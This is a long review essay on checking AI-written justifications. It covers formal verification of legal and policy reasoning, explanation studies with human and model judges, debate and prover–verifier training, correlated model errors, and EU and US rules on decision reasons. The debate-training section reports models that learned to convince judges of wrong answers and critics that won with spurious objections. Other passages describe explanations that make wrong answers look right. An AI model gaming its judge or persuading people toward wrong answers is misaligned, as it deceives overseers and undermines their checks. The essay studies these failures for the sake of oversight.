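Prolog reduced the number of wrong answers for all three models. But when the model had to translate the law as well, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also got fewer cases right than they did by calculating directly. Results were best when people had formalized the law beforehand. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better with every method.

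Since the Prolog engine follows its rules exactly, nearly all the errors in the second and third versions must be formalization errors. When the older Llama 3.3 70B translated both the law and the facts, 44 of its programs ran, and 43 of those returned the wrong tax. An auditor who checked only that each program had executed correctly would have passed all 44.

With the law already formalized, Jurayj and colleagues reduced wrong answers from 8 to 5 by accepting an answer only if two separately written GPT-4.1 programs agreed on it, but abstentions rose from 5 to 14. When they instead required the program to agree with GPT-4.1's own calculation, there were no wrong answers, but the system abstained in 53 cases. Two different methods are less likely to make the same mistake than two runs of one method.

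Jurayj and colleagues also argue that a program is better for auditing than a chain of thought, because the system is guaranteed to have reached its figure by following the program. This advantage is real because the software takes the amount from the Prolog engine that runs the program. We therefore know that the program produced the amount, without having to plant hints to test it.

The guarantee doesn't cover why the model wrote that program. Something like the minister's promise could still influence how the model interpreted an ambiguous statute. The guarantee also disappears if the model answers first and then writes a program to match.

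### Three translations of one answer

Amazon sells a tool for companies whose chatbots answer questions about their policies, such as an airline's refund terms. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates the company's policy document into logical rules, which an expert can then correct.
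2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, compares the three translations. By default, the tool continues only if all three are equivalent.
4. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. If the conclusion could be either true or false, the tool gives an example of each.

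The last step can produce very good explanations. In one example, a park charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10 percent tax. Visitors can also pay part of the fee with park credit, which costs 60 cents per dollar of credit, but the senior discount then drops to 25 percent. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

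The solver disproved the answer "no" by finding a cheaper way to pay for the visit, which costs $35.34 with $15 of credit bought for $9. Without credit, the visit costs $35.75, so "no" looks right, and two Claude models released in 2025 accepted it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the counterexample without knowing any logic.

The verdict still depends on how the policy is read. The policy applies the tax to the "final expense", which is encoded in the formalization as what the visitor actually pays. If the term meant the admission fee before credit, the cheaper way would cost $35.94 and the chatbot would have been right.

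An and colleagues tested the tool on 1,689 decisions with policy translations that no expert had corrected. It wrongly approved 10 answers, which they report as 99.4 percent soundness, defined as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

A tool that approved nothing would score 100 percent on this measure of soundness, and this tool approved only 14.9 percent of the answers that deserved approval. For someone looking at an approved answer, the relevant figure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 10 of 179, or 5.6 percent. Three language models that judged the answers without a solver were wrong in 7.6 percent of their approvals, but they approved more than twice as many correct answers. Most of the improvement in soundness therefore came from approving fewer answers.

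Companies may reasonably prefer that tradeoff, since a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. Three rounds of revision with the tool's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent on policies from six businesses. But the wrong approvals show that three models can agree on the same misreading.

Human correction helped more. An and colleagues spent several hours revising the translation of an airline's refund policy. Before the revision, 2 of the tool's 13 approvals were wrong. Afterwards, none of its 20 approvals were wrong, although 20 cases are too few to rule out an error rate above 10 percent. The tool also approved 45.5 percent of the answers that deserved approval, up from 25 percent.

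One problem in the airline policy was a pair of contradictory rules. Early in the document, the airline says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it makes exceptions, such as for passengers it refused to let board. The automatic translation turned both into strict rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund.

In classical logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so a plain proof checker would have accepted a derivation that this passenger was owed a million euros. Amazon's tool avoids this by first testing whether the premises are compatible with the policy, and reporting "impossible" if they aren't. The ministry would need the same test before it relied on a formal version of its housing regulation, which surely has exceptions too.

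Much of the advice on raising the ceiling can't be put into logic. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, describe a compromise for such texts. One language model extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the reasoning, so that it can't leave out a constraint because the reasoning violates it. Another turns the reasoning into steps, each marked as an assumption, a calculation, a deduction or the conclusion. A program then redoes every calculation and checks that no step relies on a later one. A language model judges the deductions that depend on the meaning of ordinary words.

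With the housing advice, the program could confirm that 40,000 households at 1,500 euros each cost 60 million euros, which is less than the reserve of 80 million. The language model would assess the step from "tenants have a better claim" to "raise the ceiling". The ministry should report the two kinds of result separately, because marking the whole text "verified" would make the model's assessment look as reliable as the arithmetic.

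### When the exact answer comes first

Sometimes a program can work out the full, exact result, and the language model only puts it into readable form. Anyone can then compare the text with that result.

Companies that store data in the cloud write access-control rules, which determine who may open which files. Vatsa and colleagues asked language models to explain sets of these rules and predict whether each set would allow or deny 20 requests. When the models rebuilt the rules from their own explanations and then explained the rebuilt version, the two explanations were very similar. But the reasoning models predicted only 59 to 68 percent of the requests correctly. Guessing would have given 50 percent, since half of the requests were allowed.

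Their own tool doesn't ask the language model to work out the rules. It first computes an exact pattern that covers all permitted files and no others. For a musician who wanted to publish some songs and lyrics, that pattern was more than 4,000 characters long. A language model then proposes a shorter pattern, and the tool counts how many possible file names the two have in common:

J = (names that both patterns allow) / (names that at least one allows).

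If J falls below a threshold the user chose, the tool discards the short pattern and shows the exact one. In the musician's case, J was 1 and the short pattern had two parts, one for the songs and one for the lyrics. J averaged 0.93 across 746 sets of rules from three cloud providers. In a user study, people reviewing a change to the rules got 93 percent of the hardest questions right with the tool and 39 percent without it.

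The average doesn't show how much the results varied. For the 546 sets of rules from Amazon's cloud, 497 of the short patterns were perfect, while 27 had practically nothing in common with the exact pattern. The threshold would catch those 27, but it's less good at catching small differences that matter. If the exact pattern allows a million file names and the short one adds a single file with everyone's salaries, J is 0.999999. An administrator worried about such a file should set the threshold at 1 or ask to see the differences.

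*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses exact results to grade language models that explain automated decisions. The decisions come from a policy, a rule that selects an action in every situation, such as a trained program that steers a robot. The exact results come from a model checker, a program that goes through every state such a system could reach and computes, for example, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each one.

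Suppose a robot on a slippery grid moves left, and a language model explains that moving right would have led to a dead end. The model checker can determine whether that is true. Gross and Spieker asked three language models about individual facts of this kind in seven small environments, including a river-crossing puzzle and a simplified stock market. They asked which action was best or worst, which of two states was safer, and whether the goal was still reachable. Where they could, they picked the cases most likely to make a model answer wrongly.

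Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, averaged 85 percent, the mid-sized Gemma 4 31B averaged 70 percent, and the tiny Gemma 3 1B averaged 43 percent. Random answers scored 51 percent. Scores varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 99 percent on the river-crossing puzzle but only 59 percent on a scheduling problem with random delays, where random answers scored 53 percent.

Gross and Spieker call this a test of faithfulness to the environment. It tests premise claims, in the terms used for the housing advice. A model that can't tell a dead end from an open path will give bad explanations, so failing is informative. Passing shows much less, because the robot may have moved left for some other reason, and the test compares answers with the best possible behaviour, not with what a particular trained policy does. Gross and Spieker also note that passing doesn't show that a model's wording is causally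 faithful to its own computation. They hope the scores will indicate how far to trust the same models where no exact answer exists, but the gap between the puzzle and the scheduling problem suggests that relying on the scores this way would be risky.

### Knowing that a result holds and understanding why

Ana's derivation is so short that anyone who checks it also understands why she gets the allowance. With longer derivations, the two come apart.

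In October 2026, OpenAI announced a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five physicists formed a committee to examine it. According to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), the Lean version was to come out before the 1,147-page version.

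Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee didn't need to go through the logic, because a computer checks whether the formal proof is valid. They say the hard question is whether the proved theorem is the one OpenAI announced, so much of the committee's work went into making sure that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use.

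The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. The problem was the same as with the word "income" in Ana's case, and solving it took people who knew what the theorem was supposed to mean.

So the result holds and physicists can build on it, but understanding it is a separate task. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the job of the wider collaboration around the committee as interpreting the result, and the committee plans meetings to help physicists understand it. Someone who understands a proof can tell which assumptions are essential, whether the method would carry over to a related problem, and which earlier ideas it depends on. The checker reports none of this. The committee found that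 OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that doesn't affect whether a proof passes.

Suppose a conference wanted evidence of understanding as well as a valid proof, and required authors to explain their papers on video. The video couldn't replace checking the proof, since someone can explain a false theorem well. It wouldn't be a very strict test of understanding either, because an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and viewers couldn't interrupt with questions. But it would require a person who can say why the result is true, which a Lean file can't provide.

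If a checker accepts a derivation of the 36,000-euro ceiling, an official can tell parliament that the figure follows from the premises. If the checker still accepts the derivation after someone deletes the premise about evictions, the official can add that the figure doesn't depend on that premise. But if a member asks why the ceiling should rise with rents rather than wages, the derivation only states that rule as a premise, so the official needs someone who can explain the reason for it.

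## Can readers or rival models tell a sound justification from an unsound one?

A proof checker can't settle whether the ceiling should follow rents or wages, or most of the other questions in the housing advice. A person or another model has to read the reasons and judge them. How well that works depends largely on how much effort checking a reason takes compared with producing it.

### When checking is cheap

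A model may search hundreds of documents to find the study behind its eviction figure. If it cites the page, an official can check in a few minutes whether the figure is there, and anyone can check the multiplication of 40,000 by 1,500.

Now suppose the model reviews 30 studies with mixed results and concludes that higher allowances don't, on balance, push up rents. By opening one study, the official can confirm only what that study found. To check the overall judgment, the official would have to read the other 29, decide how much weight each deserves and search for studies the model left out, which is about as much work as writing the review. Even if the review reports every study accurately, its conclusion could be wrong because the model gave too little weight to cities with few vacant flats.

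People seem to consider how much effort it takes to check an AI's answers. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post, describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. The researchers suggested that explanations may have failed to help in earlier studies because they didn't make the AI's answers easier to check.

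### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 100 students solved visual puzzles by picking the shape that completes a pattern. Twenty worked alone. The others saw an AI's answer, which was wrong on four puzzles out of ten, and some of them also saw a written explanation or the AI's probability for each option. The recovery rate, meaning how often students rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one, was 16.2 percent with the written explanation and 37.5 percent with the probabilities.

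That gap is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. With only 20 people in each group, the differences across conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The two groups also got their answers from different AI systems, which made different mistakes. A list of probabilities also shows people who doubt the first answer a second one, which may be why recovery was higher than the 24.6 percent that people got right on their own.

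According to SmarterArticles, the paper's first version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The revised version drops that claim, and its other main experiment supports dropping it. In that experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right six times in ten.

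| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Recovery from the AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the model | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Only the group with the model's explanations did better than the AI would have done alone, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The explanations probably helped because they and the question are both text. If the model writes that an argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can check the passage. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn a verbal description back into shapes. The experiments differed in other ways too, so Cohen and colleagues can't isolate the cause.

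Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller test with the visual puzzles, 27 people answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent and left their confidence about the same. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 percent.

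In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short table of facts and a model's prediction, and three quarters also saw the model's explanation. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

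People can learn which models to trust if they find out the correct answers afterward. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right model 67 percent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent. Arguing for the truth helped only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

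The official gets little feedback of this kind, because nobody will know how many households claim until well after the ceiling changes. Questioning the model isn't a reliable substitute. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who could question a model were more accurate than the model alone.

Common sense also only partly protects readers from unsound justifications. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), model-written arguments shifted people's ratings of how plausible an answer was, even on everyday questions and even in favour of implausible answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right.

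### Which steps did the model use?

All of these experiments test whether readers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a chain of thought influenced the rest. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, had the model regenerate a later sentence, and checked whether its meaning changed. They then asked readers which of four earlier sentences had influenced the later one.

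In one problem, a man called James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that restated the problem didn't change this one, presumably because the model could still read the problem itself. The earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did affect it.

Eighty readers answered 50 such questions and were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 percent. Nobody scored above 48 percent. On the 25 questions where at least half the readers chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40 percent of the time.

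An official who underlines the sentences that seem most important to the argument therefore learns little about which ones influenced the model. But the experiment doesn't show that people can't judge whether the argument is sound. Any of these readers could have confirmed that James runs 540 metres a week. The test also counts changes in what the model wrote next, and those changes may not affect its answer.

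### Models as judges

Developers often use another model as the judge because it is cheaper and faster than a person. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such judges on questions about images, including charts and medical scans. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation.

On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers shown without an explanation and 29.7 percent of those shown with an ordinary one. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer more than a third of the time, compared with 10 percent for empty filler text.

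The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3 to 12.6 percent. Their overall accuracy therefore fell by less than 2 points, and a company that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the problem. To find out what had changed, Cai and colleagues calculated

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)].

W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, R is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. The averages above give a d′ of about 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations therefore made the judges much more lenient but barely improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Marusich and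 colleagues found a similar pattern in people.

Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques misled the judges about as often as plain ones. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. However, explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions.

### Adding an opponent

Someone who reads only the case for a conclusion has to find its weak points alone. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a second model should find them. In a debate, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

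In the housing case, one model could defend the ceiling of 36,000 euros while its opponent looks for the most damaging objection. The opponent might write that hardly any flats are vacant, so landlords would take the money. The official then only has to check the vacancy figure instead of the whole case. The argument for debate is that a false case has a flaw somewhere and an opponent who gains by exposing it will do so, which should make lying harder than refuting a lie.

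That argument is strongest when the judge can check the flaw. It is much weaker for the 30 mixed studies, because each side could accurately cite 15 of them and the official would still have to weigh all 30.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that early debate experiments had mixed results. Debate helped judges answer questions about a long passage that only the debaters could see, but it helped less when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

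Elasky and colleagues then tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Useful objections were often concrete, such as an input that made a program fail. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible.

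*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit for human judges. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who instead questioned a single model arguing for one side, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Results for model judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while the small Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

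Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches, equally for true and false accusations, to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to the facts that side had presented first. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side. The effect is probably smaller in an average debate, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge. But a model that learns by trial and error which speeches win would make a similar selection.

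### Training with a critic

Debate may matter more during training, when a model has thousands of chances to discover what its judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared training with and without a critic on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is training in which a model judge supplies the reward.) The version with a critic works as follows:

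1. A model writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, writes a critique of the solution.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Training adjusts the model to earn more in both roles.

Without the critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answers. The critic closed 45 percent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3, but that is only about 2 points. It was more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because someone training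 a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and it won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also left less room for legitimate objections. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by another group, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

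### Training a model to be checkable

Prover–verifier training aims to make the text itself easier to check. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. In some rounds, the prover must argue for a wrong answer. The verifier learns from known answers to distinguish correct solutions from these arguments, while the prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier can recognize.

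Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, state the goal as two conditions. Completeness means the verifier accepts every correct solution the prover writes. Soundness means no text can make the verifier accept a wrong answer. Training can only approximate soundness, because nobody can try every possible text.

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained this way solved 60 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80 percent. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. In their tests, the solver scored 57.0 percent and the rewritten solutions 56.9 percent, while a single model with ordinary prover–verifier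 training scored 22.3 percent. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a rewrite "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, whether or not it reports how the solver got there. The rewrite may be an excellent justification, but it is no evidence that the stated reasons produced the answer. The method also needs thousands of problems with known answers. Nobody has a comparable collection of housing policies marked right or wrong, so a ministry would have to hope that training on math problems carries over to policy advice.

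### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A ministry could simply show the four reasons to a second model and see whether it agrees. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much such agreement is worth. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

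where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7 percent (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09). If they make exactly the same mistakes, it is 10 percent, and the second model adds nothing.

Models trained on much of the same text are likely to share mistakes, such as a wrong rent figure that many websites repeat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

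In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped little. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. In a study that Gorbett and colleagues cite, nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

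High agreement among models can hide a problem that a comparison with people would reveal. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what students had misunderstood in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the other system's confident mistakes.

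Letting judges talk to each other can make their judgments worse. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right (25.8 percent) than when they were wrong (17.7 percent). Discussion did help seven-judge panels drawn from a mix of five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Human judges did best when they voted separately and confident votes counted for more. Their accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent, and discussion added nothing.

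Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that taking the majority answer across several models can be a good way to choose between solutions, provided that their errors are sufficiently independent. The ministry can look for shared mistakes by asking two models the question about tenants and first-time buyers, then asking it again with the two groups swapped. If both models say yes both times, they share at least one mistake. They could still share a mistake even if each model's answers are consistent.

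Disagreement between models helps the official more. If one model accepts the forecast of 40,000 new claims and another rejects it because the method leaves out people who never apply, the official knows what to look up first.

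## What do law and professional standards ask of the reasons for a decision?

An official who acts on a model's advice will usually have to defend the decision to someone else, such as a rejected applicant, a judge or a parliamentary committee. Most of the rules on what that defence must contain predate language models, and their requirements differ. Some require a true account of what caused the decision, some require reasons good enough to support it, and some require a record that outsiders can check. Whether a model may write the reasons after the conclusion is fixed depends on which of these the rule requires.

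### The procedure actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

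A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including her score, showed very good credit standing. The explanation was easy to follow but didn't match the refusal.

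The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real profile differed from the one she had received, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the real one. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company had to explain the system even if it was complex.

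The explanation has to be faithful, and an ordinary person has to be able to understand it. An attribution graph of a language model would be too hard for an ordinary person to understand. A fluent self-explanation would be easy enough to follow, but nobody would know whether it was faithful without testing it.

The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, and an explanation of this form could meet both requirements. Suppose a model handles applications for the housing allowance by itself and refuses Bruno, the tenant with the unregistered lease. The ministry could tell Bruno that he would have received the allowance with a registered lease, and check this by rerunning his application many times with only that fact changed. If the model still refuses, perhaps because of his address, the explanation is false,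 even though the lease rule fully justifies the refusal. Applying the judgment this way is an extrapolation, since the case concerned a credit score and no court appears to have applied it to a language model's explanation of its own decision.

However, the person concerned may not be able to do the checking. An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed what that person would need: her data, the formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court thought no one could verify the company's account without all of this, but the Court of Justice didn't adopt the list. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a data protection authority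 or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

For a language model, the most useful thing to give the authority would be access to the system itself, with the original prompt and settings, so that the authority could rerun Bruno's application.

### When an official signs the decision

These GDPR rights don't cover the decision whether to raise the ceiling, because a minister makes it and it isn't about an individual. It is less clear whether they cover refusals when an official signs whatever the model recommends. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Bruno's case might still fall under the GDPR if the official who signs never departs from the model's recommendation.

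Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies when someone makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human signed the decision.

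The first part of that right concerns what caused the decision in the office, rather than in the model. The ministry would have to say, truthfully, whether the model sorted the applications, recommended the refusal or only drafted the letter. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is more ambiguous. It could mean the facts and rules that led to the refusal, or those that support it. If the second reading is right, a model could draft that part after the decision, provided the official checked it. No court appears to have chosen between these readings.

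The right's start date is also uncertain. It was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 changed the timetable. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment didn't postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026.

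Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement, not the one on high-risk systems, which favours the earlier date. But the right exists only if a system counts as high-risk, so a ministry could argue that nobody can exercise it until the rules for classifying those systems apply. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, a ministry that already uses a model to assess applications would be prudent to assume that it owes explanations now.

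The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes proposed GDPR amendments that were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act became law.

### Reasons that come too late

American courts judge a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that the earlier rulings didn't support the order. The Court also refused to consider the Commission's argument that its own experience with reorganizations justified the result, because the Commission hadn't relied on that experience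 when it issued the order.

The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time basing it on its experience. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order. The second set of reasons counted because the agency itself had adopted them in a decision, instead of leaving its lawyers to supply them in court. It didn't matter that the Commission had presumably known which result it wanted before it wrote them.

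Judges normally presume that an agency's official reasons are its real ones, and they avoid examining what officials were thinking, so *Chenery* isn't a test of faithfulness in the researchers' sense.

The Supreme Court departed from that presumption in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since shortly after he took office, and that Commerce officials had spent months looking for another department to request it.

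A majority of the justices held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. A different majority still sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared contrived. The Court didn't think good reasons were enough, in a case very close to that of the model whose four good reasons played no part in its advice.

The Court didn't demand full disclosure either. It accepted that new officials arrive with policy preferences and that an agency may have reasons it doesn't mention. But it rejected a stated reason that had almost nothing to do with the decision. In the terms Zaman and Srivastava use for chains of thought, an account can survive review if it is incomplete but not if it is false.

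### What this means for reasons that a model writes

No court appears to have applied either American case to reasons written by a language model, so the following example is analysis. Suppose an American agency raises the ceiling for a housing allowance and someone sues. If the agency's lawyers ask a model for supporting reasons, *Chenery* excludes any that the agency didn't give when it made the decision, however good they are.

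If the head of the agency reads the model's four reasons before deciding, finds them convincing and publishes them with the decision, they become the agency's own grounds. Junior staff routinely draft such documents, and it shouldn't matter that a model drafted this one. It probably shouldn't matter either if a stray remark in the prompt swayed the model, because the court is reviewing the agency's reasons for acting.

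The case is harder if the head of the agency has already settled on the new ceiling because of a political promise, and asks a model for respectable reasons before announcing it. The timing satisfies *Chenery*, but the census case might still apply if the promise was the whole explanation. A saved prompt asking for "four good reasons to raise the ceiling" would be damaging evidence, but the people suing might never see it. American courts usually review only the record that the agency compiles, and agencies usually leave internal drafts out of it. In the census case, the trial judge ordered the government to produce evidence beyond that record. The Supreme Court said the order was premature but let the evidence stand.

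Models also make this kind of pretext much easier to produce. Ross's department needed months to find someone to request the citizenship question, and the search left emails behind. A model can produce four reasons for any ceiling in seconds, and the only record may be a chat that nobody saved.

If an agency lets a model decide individual claims and sends out the model's explanation unread, the argument for ignoring how the model reached its answer no longer works. Nobody at the agency has adopted the reasons, so there is no human judgment for a court to review. The court could still treat the explanation as the agency's official grounds, or it could ask whether those grounds influenced the decision, which would require the kinds of experiments that researchers run on models.

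### Standards that an evaluator can apply to the text

Intelligence analysts rarely defend their work in court, but they often give advice that nobody can check for years, as with the forecast of 40,000 new claims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for writing such advice in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Directive 203.

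The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate information from assumptions and judgments. If an important assumption might be wrong, they should explain what would follow. They should also assess plausible alternatives and acknowledge significant evidence against their view. Words for probability have fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
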